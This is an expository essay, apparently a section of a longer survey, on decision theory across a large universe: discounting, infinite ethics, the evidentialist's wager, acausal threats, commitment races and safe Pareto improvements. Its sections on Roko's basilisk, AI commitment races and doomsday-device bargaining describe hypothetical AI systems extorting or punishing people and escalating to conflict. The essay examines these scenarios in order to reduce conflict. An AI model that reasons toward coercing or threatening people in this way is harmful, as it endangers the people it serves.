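Leaving the decision to better-informed successors also has a drawback. The more the successors learn about what distant agents do, the less further evidence their own choice gives them about it, so they would need to learn what those agents value without learning what those agents have chosen.

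## Time horizons, discounting and infinite totals

In the argument for cooperating across a large universe, a benefit has the same weight wherever and whenever it arrives. Many people give less weight to a benefit in a thousand years than to one today, for different reasons. They may have a *time horizon*, a moment after which nothing matters to them, such as the death of their youngest grandchild. They may have a *pure time preference*, giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Or they may care just as much about the distant future but doubt that benefits promised that far ahead will arrive.

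Impatience and doubt can produce the same discount. An impatient person might multiply a benefit by 0.99 for every year of delay, and so might a patient person who thinks each year brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cancel the benefit. But only the second person should change their valuation on learning that no disaster is coming. Doubt about whether a distant partner will cooperate is already part of the correlation strength, so an agent that also discounts for it counts it twice.

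### What impatience rules out

An agent doesn't have to care about the distant future to reason acausally. Suppose two exact copies play the twin prisoner's dilemma this afternoon and get their payoffs at once. If they follow evidential or functional decision theory, they cooperate even if neither cares about anything after midnight.

Discounting matters when the benefit comes long after the cost. If the benefit *b* arrives *t* years after the cost *c*, and *d* is the yearly discount factor, an evidential agent cooperates when the correlation strength times *d*^*t* is above *c*/*b*. The table shows how large the benefit must be to make cooperating with an exact copy worthwhile when *d* is 0.99.

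| Delay | Weight the benefit keeps | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| **10 years** | 90% | 1.1 |
| **100 years** | 37% | 2.7 |
| **1,000 years** | 0.004% | About 23,000 |
| **10,000 years** | About 2 × 10^−42 % | About 4 × 10^43 |

With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the benefit is twice the cost, the copy's help must arrive within about 69 years. A stronger correlation can't make up for a longer delay, because the correlation with an exact copy is already as strong as possible.

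In a trade across time, the later partner must give something up for a benefit that arrived long before it made its choice. However patient it is, it has no reason to do so unless it cares about the past.

Economists also discount future money because one could invest the money now and have more later. Sandberg and Manheim argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that this reason can support only a very low rate over long periods. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 100,000 years, it would end up 10^860 times its present size. But nobody can travel faster than light, so the matter within our reach grows at most with the cube of time, much more slowly than compound interest. Even if we instantly turned all the matter in the galaxy into people, each producing as much as today's entire world economy, growth over the period would average about 0.1 percent a year. At that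 rate, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps 37 percent of its weight. The argument doesn't affect people who discount because they are impatient, and Sandberg and Manheim accept that it is less relevant to those who discount for risk.

### Dating events without a common clock

An agent that discounts later benefits has to know how much later they arrive, but there may be no fact about this when the benefits are in a region out of contact with its own. According to relativity, if two events are so far apart that light can't travel from either one to the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first, and neither is wrong. Choices made by agents who can't affect each other are often separated in this way.

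In place of a common clock, cosmologists can date an event by the time since the Big Bang, as measured by someone moving along with the surrounding matter. This works across an evenly expanding universe but not for a universe that shares no past with ours. Simulations raise a further problem, because a computer might run a thousand simulated years in an afternoon, or pause for a century between two simulated seconds. An impatient agent would have to decide which clock its discount rate follows, and impatience alone gives it no basis for choosing.

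It could instead discount exponentially with distance. In an infinite universe of roughly even density, this would keep the total finite, because the volume within a given distance grows only with the cube of that distance. But people in different places would then give different weights to the same events, which is hard to defend as a moral view. Discounting for distance would also remove the reason to trade with distant partners.

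### Patience in repeated games

Patience can also sustain cooperation when the same two players meet repeatedly. Suppose that each threatens to defect for ever after a single defection by the other. Let *d* now be the discount factor per round. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates gets 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *d*). A player who defects gets 2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if *d* is at least 1/2.

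In general, the discount factor has to reach *c*/*b*, the same threshold that applies to the correlation strength in a single round, though the reasons differ. In the repeated game, defecting today *causes* the other player to defect tomorrow, and the discount factor determines how much tomorrow matters. In the single round, defecting is evidence that the other player is defecting now.

Cooperation in the repeated game also needs an open-ended future. If both players know which round is the last, causal agents will defect in it because no punishment can follow. The threat of punishment then can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Twins, by contrast, can cooperate even in a round they know is their last.

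An evidential agent can combine the two reasons to cooperate. Suppose the other player will cooperate if the agent does, and has a 20 percent chance of defecting in the same round if the agent defects. Defecting is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 rather than 2, so a discount factor of 0.375 is enough to sustain cooperation. Agents in unreachable galaxies can't use the threat, because they would never see each other defect.

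### When both totals are infinite

An agent with no time horizon and a discount factor of 1 treats all times alike, which many philosophers think morality requires. But the total value it assigns to an outcome may be infinite. With an annual discount factor of 0.99, one unit of value a year forever is worth 100 units in total. With a factor of 1, the total is infinite, as it is for two units a year, so the agent can't rank the two streams by comparing their totals.

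*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) illustrates the difficulty with an altruistic version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only Box B, and is empty otherwise. If the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, infinitely many exact copies of the chooser face the same choice. Taking only Box B is evidence that infinitely many copies save ten lives each, while taking both boxes is evidence that infinitely many copies save one life each. The two totals are equal by the usual arithmetic of infinite sets, so an evidential agent seems to have no reason to prefer either option.

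Infinite totals are easier for a causal agent to handle than for an evidential one. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that under many ways of extending ordinary theories of value to infinite worlds, an agent that can affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed. An evidential agent can't ignore the rest, because its choice is evidence about what happens there. Discounting would make its totals finite, but Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that it would also remove much of the case for caring about the distant future.

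### Rules for comparing infinite worlds

One could compare two worlds inside a sphere around the chooser and let the sphere grow. One world is better if it contains more value at every size beyond a certain point. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule of this kind in 1997, and economists use similar *overtaking* rules for streams of value over time. A sphere containing a thousand copies has 10,000 saved lives if they take one box and 1,000 if they take both, and the gap widens as the sphere grows. *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (Arntzenius, 2014) extends the rule from worlds to risky acts by comparing the *expected* value in each region.

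Wilkinson's *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022) uses a stricter condition called Expansionism, which requires the same world to come out better whatever point the sphere starts from. Distant partners who follow it can't disagree merely because they are in different places.

These rules depend on how value is arranged. Suppose infinitely many places have a value of 1 and infinitely many have −1. If the growing sphere reaches good and bad places alternately, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the rule doesn't determine whether this world is better than an empty one. If it reaches two good places for every bad one, the total grows without limit, though there are still infinitely many of each. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar problem with the boxes. Some agents may tend to do the opposite of what the chooser does. If the people those agents save all lived closer to the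 chooser than anyone else whose life was at stake, Arntzenius's rule would favour taking both boxes, even though changing where people live changed nobody's welfare. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both.

Another approach is to divide the value in a region by its volume and take the limit as the region grows. The average number of lives saved is then ten times as high if the copies take one box. But no finite change affects the average, not even curing a billion people. A causal agent using this rule would therefore have no reason to help anyone within its reach, and an evidential agent would have one only because helping them is evidence about infinitely many others.

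Nick Bostrom proposed in 2011 to measure the value of worlds with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. One infinite total can then be ten times another, and an agent can multiply either by a probability in the usual way. But assigning the numbers requires choosing which infinite sets of regions count as nearly all regions. In the world where good and bad places alternate, one choice makes the total 1 and another makes it 0. Arntzenius criticises the approach because the choice is arbitrary.

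One can also weight each moment of experience by simplicity. The weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that picks out the moment, and with a suitable programming language the weights add up to no more than 1. The total value is then finite if there is a limit to how good a single moment can be. The essay *On infinite ethics* suggests that this condition may be a dodge, because philosophers regularly discuss worlds in which value rises from place to place without limit. The rule also discounts by length of description instead of by time, so if two people have identical lives, the one whose location has a shorter description counts for more.

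Finally, utility might have an upper limit, so that additions to a very good world matter less and less. This keeps every expected utility finite, but it doesn't help someone choosing between the boxes. If utility depends on the total, both infinite worlds reach the limit and are equally good. One argument for a limit is the "Dutch book" argument that an agent without one may accept an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, so reasonable agents may have unlimited utilities.

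### What no ranking can do

No rule can remove all these difficulties, because some of the principles behind them contradict each other. In one endless future, every even-numbered year is good and every odd-numbered year is neutral. A second future is the same, except that year 1 is good too. The second seems better, since it is better in one year and worse in none. But both have infinitely many good years and infinitely many neutral ones, so one can turn either into the other by rearranging the years. If a ranking treats all times alike, in the sense that rearranging the years never affects it, then the two futures must rank equally.

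A weaker requirement is that a ranking ignore rearrangements of finitely many years. Overtaking rules satisfy it but leave many pairs of futures unranked. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no way of assigning numbers to futures can both ignore such rearrangements and always give a higher number to a future that is better in some years and worse in none. The axiom of choice guarantees that a complete ranking without numbers can meet both conditions, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later proved that nobody can write such a ranking down explicitly.

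*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* uses an impossibility result of this kind to defend rules based on position in space and time. Giving moral importance to location departs from traditional consequentialism, but it is unfair to reject a rule for failing to do what no rule can. The alternative is to accept gaps in the ranking of worlds. As MacAskill and colleagues report, Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who keeps the Pareto principle and some other plausible assumptions must accept that a great many infinite worlds are incomparable.

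Distant traders therefore also have to agree, without talking, on how to compare infinite worlds. If one compares them over growing regions and another won't compare them at all, they may not both see a gain from the same deal. Under the growing-region rules, the arithmetic of cooperation stays much the same, except that the density of each kind of agent replaces the number.

### Risk aversion among many copies

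Correlated copies also affect how much risk an altruist should take. Suppose a rescuer can save one drowning person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more people on average (about 1.03), but many people would rather not risk saving nobody. Decision theorists can represent this caution with a utility function such as the square root of the number saved. The certain rescue then has a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.17.

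Wilkinson argues that EDT gives the rescuer more reason to gamble. If a thousand agents, including the rescuer, will all choose alike, an evidential agent has to evaluate a thousand gambles together, and good luck in some offsets bad luck in others. A thousand certain rescues have a utility of 31.6, and a thousand independent gambles have an expected utility of about 31.9. The gambles are now slightly better, but they still save fewer people almost half the time.

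More cautious agents need more copies before they prefer the gambles. One version of the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two independent tries. An agent who follows it would prefer the gambles only if there were roughly 16,500 of them. Agents with some attitudes to risk would prefer the certain rescues for any finite number.

With infinitely many correlated agents, risk aversion makes no difference. With probability 1, the option with the higher average pulls ahead as the sphere grows and stays ahead. Its outcome is therefore better according to Expansionism, and even a very cautious agent prefers an outcome that is certain to be better. If the two averages are equal, the lead keeps changing and neither option ranks above the other under Expansionism. Wilkinson allows that some agents may do the opposite of what the chooser does,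 as long as they are a minority, and that the universe may be finite. To stay cautious despite a fair chance of infinitely many copies, an agent would need something as extreme as a utility function with an upper limit.

The argument works only if luck in one place is nearly independent of luck in another. Wilkinson thinks outcomes give less evidence about each other the farther apart they are. This is plausible for roulette wheels and weather, but not for uncertainty about a law of nature, because the law may be the same everywhere. If a rescue depends on whether a chemical reaction is possible, either all the copies succeed or all of them fail, so adding copies doesn't spread the risk. Wilkinson's argument therefore gives evidential altruists a reason to be less cautious about local accidents, but not about being wrong on a question that has the same answer for everyone. Selfish agents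 can ignore it, and people who find risk neutrality absurd can treat it as an argument against EDT.

### The case that value is finite

Sandberg and Manheim think nobody has to compare infinite totals when making a decision. They argue that unless current physics is wrong in specific ways, only a finite amount of value can depend on what we do. Our influence can't travel faster than light, the region we can reach contains a finite amount of matter, and that matter has only finitely many possible arrangements.

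This holds even for someone who thinks one thing is infinitely better than another. Suppose someone would not give up a banana for any number of blueberries. If the reachable universe can hold at most *M* blueberries, then valuing a banana at *M* + 1 blueberries leads to the same choices. Sandberg and Manheim also think people should ignore an outcome if it is so improbable that no evidence the universe could contain would convince them it had happened.

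Much of the case depends on causal influence. Sandberg and Manheim leave out the unreachable parts of the universe because our decisions can't affect them, but an evidential agent rejects this step. They acknowledge that non-causal decision theories, combined with certain cosmologies, could make infinite value relevant again. They call this use of the theories "a bit perverse", since supporters mostly defend them by the good consequences of following them. But one can consistently judge a decision rule by its consequences and count remote consequences too.

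In a forum discussion called *The upper limit of value*, a reader objected that anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that physics allows infinities faces an infinite expected value. The reader put the chance above 0.1 percent, which is too high to dismiss. Sandberg and Manheim's paper questions whether an agent must be risk-neutral about such a chance. Gains and losses even out over many separate gambles, but the question of which physical laws hold has only one answer. Wilkinson's argument doesn't establish risk neutrality in this case, because every copy in the universe may live under the same laws.

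### The evidentialist's wager

Even a finite number of correlated agents may be large enough to matter to someone who thinks EDT is probably wrong. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a person, if altruistic, should usually follow EDT anyway. Suppose the predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem is right 99 percent of the time. Taking one box saves 9.9 lives on average according to EDT, and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life whatever Box B contains. A person with 1 percent credence in EDT and 99 percent in CDT would compare 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and take both boxes.

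Now suppose that *n* other agents face similar boxes, and that each is 1 percentage point more likely to take one box if the chooser does. Each adds 0.088 lives to the stakes for EDT and nothing to the stakes for CDT. Taking one box is now better when:

0.01 × (8.8 + 0.088 × *n*) > 0.99

This holds for any *n* above 1,025. Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives of normal length, so enough people could easily face such choices even if they are a very small share of the total.

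The calculation assumes that one should hedge between decision theories as one hedges between possible outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, a person who takes both boxes gains a stick of gum under CDT but loses almost a million lives under EDT. In the second, taking both boxes gains a million lives under CDT but loses only about a stick of gum under EDT. Most people would take one box in the first case and both boxes in the second, although neither theory's recommendation changes. It also seems reckless for someone facing the cure boxes to refuse to pay $5 for a book that proves which theory is correct, even though the $5 is wasted according to either theory alone.

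Hedging between EDT and CDT requires a common unit for the stakes. Finding one is harder when someone is unsure between moral theories that value different things, whereas EDT and CDT can assign the same values to outcomes and differ only over which probabilities to use. A common unit doesn't automatically favour EDT. For instance, if the chooser has an evil twin who does half as much harm as the chooser does good, the correlation between them halves the stakes for EDT.

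Another problem is that a person who is unsure about decision theory should also be unsure whether to hedge between theories or simply follow the one they find most probable. Choosing between these two policies requires a further theory, which may also be wrong, and the regress has no obvious end. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they have no answer to this problem.

### The charge of fanaticism

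An agent is *fanatical* if it prefers a tiny probability of a large enough gain to a certain, modest one. A credence of 1 percent in EDT isn't tiny, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. But the wager also works at far lower credences. If the credence were one in a trillion, about 11 trillion weakly correlated agents would be enough to outweigh it, and 10^16 is almost a thousand times that number. In an infinite universe, under Arntzenius's rule, any credence above zero is enough. MacAskill and colleagues introduce hedging for cases in which one's credences "aren't very different", a description that hardly fits a credence of one in a trillion.

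*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. An agent that rejects it must turn down some trades of a slightly lower probability for a vastly larger gain. Its ranking of options may also have to depend on events it can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

These are real drawbacks, but they concern the probabilities of outcomes. In the wager, supporters of EDT and CDT can agree about how many agents exist and how strongly their choices are correlated, but they disagree about whether the correlation is a reason to act. Someone can therefore accept Wilkinson's defence of gambling on unlikely outcomes and still deny that a theory they consider almost certainly false should determine what they do.

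Another response is to give EDT no credence. A forum post whose title begins *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives* proposes this because of XOR blackmail, in which an evidential agent pays a blackmailer to receive good news about termites. A reader warned that if one clear failure were enough to rule out a theory, no decision theory would keep any credence, unless only fair problems counted. A less drastic option is to ignore any theory whose credence is below a threshold, such as one in a thousand. This blocks the infinite version of the wager for people who are almost certain that EDT is false. But any threshold is arbitrary, and someone who takes the long dispute over Newcomb's problem seriously would probably put EDT above it.

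People who discount the future steeply can also resist the wager. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, 10^34 agents living 10,000 years from now would together count for less than a billionth as much as one agent today.

The wager gives people who accept it a reason to follow EDT, whatever EDT recommends. It doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection to cooperating with agents whose values differ from one's own. If that objection is right, having more agents, both those who share one's values and those who don't, only strengthens the case for serving one's own values.

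## Threats, early commitments and shared norms

Most of the remote agents considered so far have offered something good. But an agent that helps others because it predicts they will help in return may also obey others because it predicts they will hurt it if it refuses.

A *threat* is a commitment to an act that would leave its maker worse off, and making it is worthwhile only if the target gives in. Suppose a threatener demands 3 units and, if the target refuses, will do 5 units of damage and lose 1 unit itself. Let *y* be the probability that the target gives in. The threat's expected value to its maker is then 3*y* − (1 − *y*) = 4*y* − 1, so it is worth making only if *y* is above 1/4. A target that treats the threat as a fixed fact would rather lose 3 than 5, so it gives in. But if the target is certain to refuse, *y* is zero, and a threatener that knows this will not make the threat.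 Compared with never having thought of each other, both sides gain from a trade, while the target of a threat can only lose.

### What an acausal threat requires

An ordinary extortionist can send a letter. If no message can get through, the target has to work out for itself that the threatener exists, what it wants and what it will do if refused. LessWrong's reference entry *Roko’s basilisk* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who will exist only after Alice has made her choice. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. A threat of this kind has three requirements:

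- The target must model the threatener well enough to know what it demands and whether it would really carry out the threat.
- The threatener must be able to predict whether the target would give in because of the threat.
- The threatener must have a reason to carry out the threat after the target has refused.

The last requirement is hard to meet because punishing Alice can't change what she did. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't spend resources on it, and Alice can see this in his code. If he follows functional or updateless decision theory, he might punish her, because his policy also determines what she finds when she models him. But this gives him a reason to punish her only if she can tell from her model whether he would do it or is bluffing.

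Let *g* be the amount by which a real willingness to punish raises the probability that the target gives in. With the same payoffs as before, a bluffer gains 3 × (*y* − *g*), because it never incurs the loss from punishing. Sincerity is therefore better only if 3*g* is greater than 1 − *y*. If the target can't tell a sincere threatener from a bluffer, *g* is zero and sincerity is never better.

### Roko's basilisk

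In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The punishment was supposedly meant to make people donate more and so bring the AI about. Roko thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument. The idea became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

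*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, and that other users promptly rejected his argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which led many outsiders to assume that the forum's users accepted the argument.

The argument fails because people can't model a superintelligence in nearly as much detail as Alice can model Bob. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail, even if they tried. Someone who vaguely imagines a vengeful AI would imagine the same thing whether or not the real one would punish anybody. In the terms used above, *g* is zero, so the AI has no reason to carry out the threat. Even if a superintelligence were very good at predicting people, it would predict that its willingness to punish them made no difference to what they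 did.

A reader of the forum essay *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked whether it could still make sense for an AI to punish people if this made them only slightly more likely to cooperate. It could, if the AI wanted their cooperation enough and its actual policy affected what they did. But the mere idea of punishment isn't evidence of that policy, because one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for giving in.

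According to the essay, LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from someone frightened by such ideas. Its author has found that further explanation rarely helps, and suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist. Another reader agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that once advanced AI existed, agents might be able to model one another well enough for threats to work.

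### Commitment races

Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units of a resource. Each can accept an even split or insist on 8.

| | The other accepts | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **One accepts** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **One insists** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If one agent has visibly committed to insisting, the other does best to accept, since 2 is better than nothing. Each therefore wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warned that this could lead agents to make commitments too soon, with disastrous results.

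Exact copies have no reason to race if they follow evidential or functional decision theory. They will both accept or both insist, and each gets 5 if they accept and 0 if they insist, so they accept. Randomising wouldn't help, because the two shares never add up to more than 10 and copies must do equally well on average. Less similar agents may also accept. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q*, accepting is worth 2 + 3*q* and insisting is worth 8 × (1 − *q*), so accepting is better when *q* is above about 55 percent.

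Causal agents can't use this argument even if they are copies. In the only equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each insists 60 percent of the time. They get 3.2 each on average, but 36 percent of the time both insist and get nothing.

The danger is greatest between dissimilar agents, because neither can treat its own restraint as evidence that the other will hold back. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

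Which agent moves first in this race depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If one agent fixes its demand before thinking about the other, the other will discover that demand when it predicts the first agent, and may adapt to it. Adopting updateless decision theory amounts to making many such commitments at once. An agent that thinks for longer before committing may learn of a demand and give in to it.

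But an agent that commits early has to do so with less information. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up at war. Their standards could be almost identical. In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, who had 15 units of resources between them, the two solutions differ by less than 0.005 units.

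Kokotajlo argues that even such capable agents may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit affects them before they have had time to think it through. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest. When Kokotajlo first heard about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

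This reply is plausible, but committing first helps only if others will give in. It also matters whether the agents will ever meet. Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019) distinguishes a copy in the next room, which the agent will interact with after deciding, from a copy in another universe, which it will never interact with. Agents who never interact have no common resource to fight over, so incompatible demands will usually just prevent a trade. One agent could still threaten to ruin something in its own region that the other values, but a war like the one Kokotajlo describes requires them to meet.

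### Refusing to give in

An agent could try to avoid giving in to another agent's demand by committing itself before it models anyone else. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), in which ASI means artificial superintelligence, relied on this idea. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster. An agent that refuses to look at the other's demand can't yield to it, but if both agents refuse, neither knows whether their demands are compatible.

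In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky favoured accepting every beneficial acausal trade and ignoring all acausal blackmail. Ignoring blackmail works well against a threatener that predicts the refusal. If the threatener predicts wrongly or has already committed itself, the target in the opening example loses 5 by refusing instead of 3 by giving in. Even with these losses, refusing is better on average if every threatener would threaten an agent that gives in, but fewer than 60 percent would carry out the threat against one that refuses.

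Defining a threat is harder. A seller who turns down a low offer may also be giving up a profitable sale in the hope that the buyer will pay more. One test is whether the target would be worse off than if the other party had never taken an interest in them. This test counts a kidnapper's demand as a threat, but not the seller's refusal.

The test doesn't settle whether insisting on 8 of the 10 units is a threat. If neither agent has a claim to the resource, the one that insists is only declining to make a deal. If each was going to get 5 anyway, the one that insists is threatening to destroy the 5 units the other would have had. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the agents need another standard to tell the cases apart. Two agents could both sincerely refuse to give in to threats and still fight because they use different standards.

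A softer policy is to accept unfair demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. If the other agent insists on 8, one accepts slightly less than 5/8 of the time, so it averages less than the 5 it would get from an even split. Under this policy, small disagreements about fairness rarely prevent a deal. If the other agent sincerely believes it deserves 5.5, one can accept almost 91 percent of the time. But the other agent must be able to predict the policy, and some value is still lost whenever the two disagree about what is fair.

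### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents who can't agree on what is fair may still be able to make their disagreements less destructive. An outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is at least as good for everyone. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who leave their decisions to representatives. They call a change in the representatives' instructions *safe* if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off, even if nobody can predict how the representatives will play.

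In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, each commission raises an army, either to seize the desert or to defend its country's territory.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

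A country could send just its leader to claim the desert, but if the other country had an army, it would invade and the unarmed country would get −5. Raising an army is therefore better for each country, whatever the other does. If neither has an army, the payoffs are the same as in the table, except that when the two make competing demands, there is no war and each gets 1.

The countries can improve on the default by telling their commissions not to raise armies but to treat competing demands as if they still gave each side −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other result stays the same.

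Neither country has to know how likely war was. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. They give neither commission a reason to demand more or less than before.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. These assumptions are modest because the commissions themselves don't change. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) use assumptions about how outcomes correspond across games to help an outsider choose which game a group should play.

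Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, or it could disarm and be invaded. It therefore needs some way to check what the other has done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify afterwards, but agents who are permanently out of contact can't check even then, so they would have to predict each other's instructions. Macé and colleagues acknowledge in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that transparency between agents may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

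In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements between AI systems. In one example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50 percent share for its values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that if the talks fail, they will fight for control without doomsday devices.

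Another method is for an agent to give its successor a *surrogate goal*, something the successor cares about but the agent doesn't. If the successor is as likely to give in to threats against this goal as to threats against the agent's real goals, and threats against the surrogate are slightly easier to carry out, a threatener will prefer to target the surrogate. Carrying out the threat then doesn't damage what the agent values.

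Making conflict less harmful may encourage agents to demand more. Suppose that in the division of 10 units, both agents got 2 instead of nothing when they both insisted. Insisting would then never be worse than accepting, so both might always insist and get 2 each, less than the 3.2 that causal agents averaged before. The improvement is safe only if the agents keep the demands they would have made without it.

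*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the idea to agents who have probabilistic beliefs about one another. According to the Center's agenda, the paper shows that such agents can each have a reason to adopt an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had conceded completely. But the result assumes that agents commit independently, can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect agents who reject the arrangement to bargain more aggressively. An agent that has already made an unconditional demand may also be unable to join. The Center gives the example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent before learning that the other has done the same.

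### Norms acceptable to many agents

Critch's case against trading with distant civilisations one at a time also applies to threats. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch recommends asking which norms most of these civilisations would accept instead of dwelling on the worst partner one can imagine. Critch thinks humanity already does something similar in moral philosophy.

Critch's main suggestion is that agents would respect one another's boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Under this norm, aliens would need some form of consent before visiting Earth. Anyone who thinks about such a boundary can easily imagine others thinking about it too, which could help distant agents reach the same norm without communicating.

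Shared norms could deter threats that a target can't deter by itself. Suppose a threat would gain the threatener 3 units, but a thousand other civilisations would each withhold a favour worth 0.01 units from anyone who made such threats. The threatener would lose favours worth 10 units in total, so the threat wouldn't be worthwhile even if the target always gave in. Critch likewise suggests that civilisations could support norms by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade.

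This seems circular, because each civilisation may support a norm only if it expects others to support it. Critch argues that this needn't lead to an endless regress, just as two FairBots can each prove that the other will cooperate. The comparison shows that agents can support a norm because they expect others to, but it doesn't show which norm they will choose.

One reader asked why civilisations wouldn't simply merge their values into a single utility function. Critch answered that they would first have to decide how to combine their values, and what to do about a civilisation that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. This is a good reason to think even a merger would need norms. It is a weaker argument for Critch's view that boundaries are more fundamental than values, since agents could settle these questions in other ways.

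The case for norms is strongest if many civilisations have similar amounts of power and can predict who breaks the rules. A civilisation that needs nothing from the others has little to lose by ignoring the norms. The thousand civilisations in the example would also have to agree on what counts as a threat, which may be no easier for them than for two agents dividing 10 units.

Another reader thought that norms among distant civilisations would do little to protect a civilisation as unprepared as ours. Critch agreed that these norms were unlikely to matter much in the near term. He did not expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, because humans often break norms they already know.

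## How people and language models decide in these problems

Psychologists have observed how people make correlated choices, and researchers now give language models the same problems. These experiments show how often people and models cooperate with a similar opponent, and sometimes why, though they don't use perfect predictors or unreachable partners.

### People who cooperate until they know

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes learned the opponent's choice before making their own. Many people defected when they knew the opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect, because a player who hasn't learned the choice knows only that the opponent cooperated *or* defected.

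The effect violates the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. According to this principle, someone who would choose an act if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it hadn't, should choose that act when they don't know. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility.

An evidential agent would behave this way without making any such mistake. Once it knows what the opponent did, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the opponent's, so it defects and gains 1. Before it knows, its choice is evidence about the opponent's, so it cooperates if the correlation is strong enough. Savage's principle is therefore not a neutral test of rationality here, because evidential theorists reject it for choices of this kind.

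Kindness doesn't explain the pattern well, because many people stopped cooperating when they learned that their opponent had cooperated. A player who cares about the opponent's payoff would still have that reason to cooperate, and a player who likes to return favours would have an even better one.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Shafir and Tversky suggested "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence something that they know it can't. Other people may believe that the influence is real. In *Causality in Solving Economic Problems* (2010), Robinson, Sloman and colleagues varied the causal structure of situations like the prisoner's dilemma and asked people to justify their choices or think aloud. People who assumed that their own action directly influenced their competitor's tended to cooperate more. They were reasoning causally from a belief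 that is false in a one-shot game with simultaneous choices, but someone who saw only their choices couldn't distinguish this from evidential reasoning.

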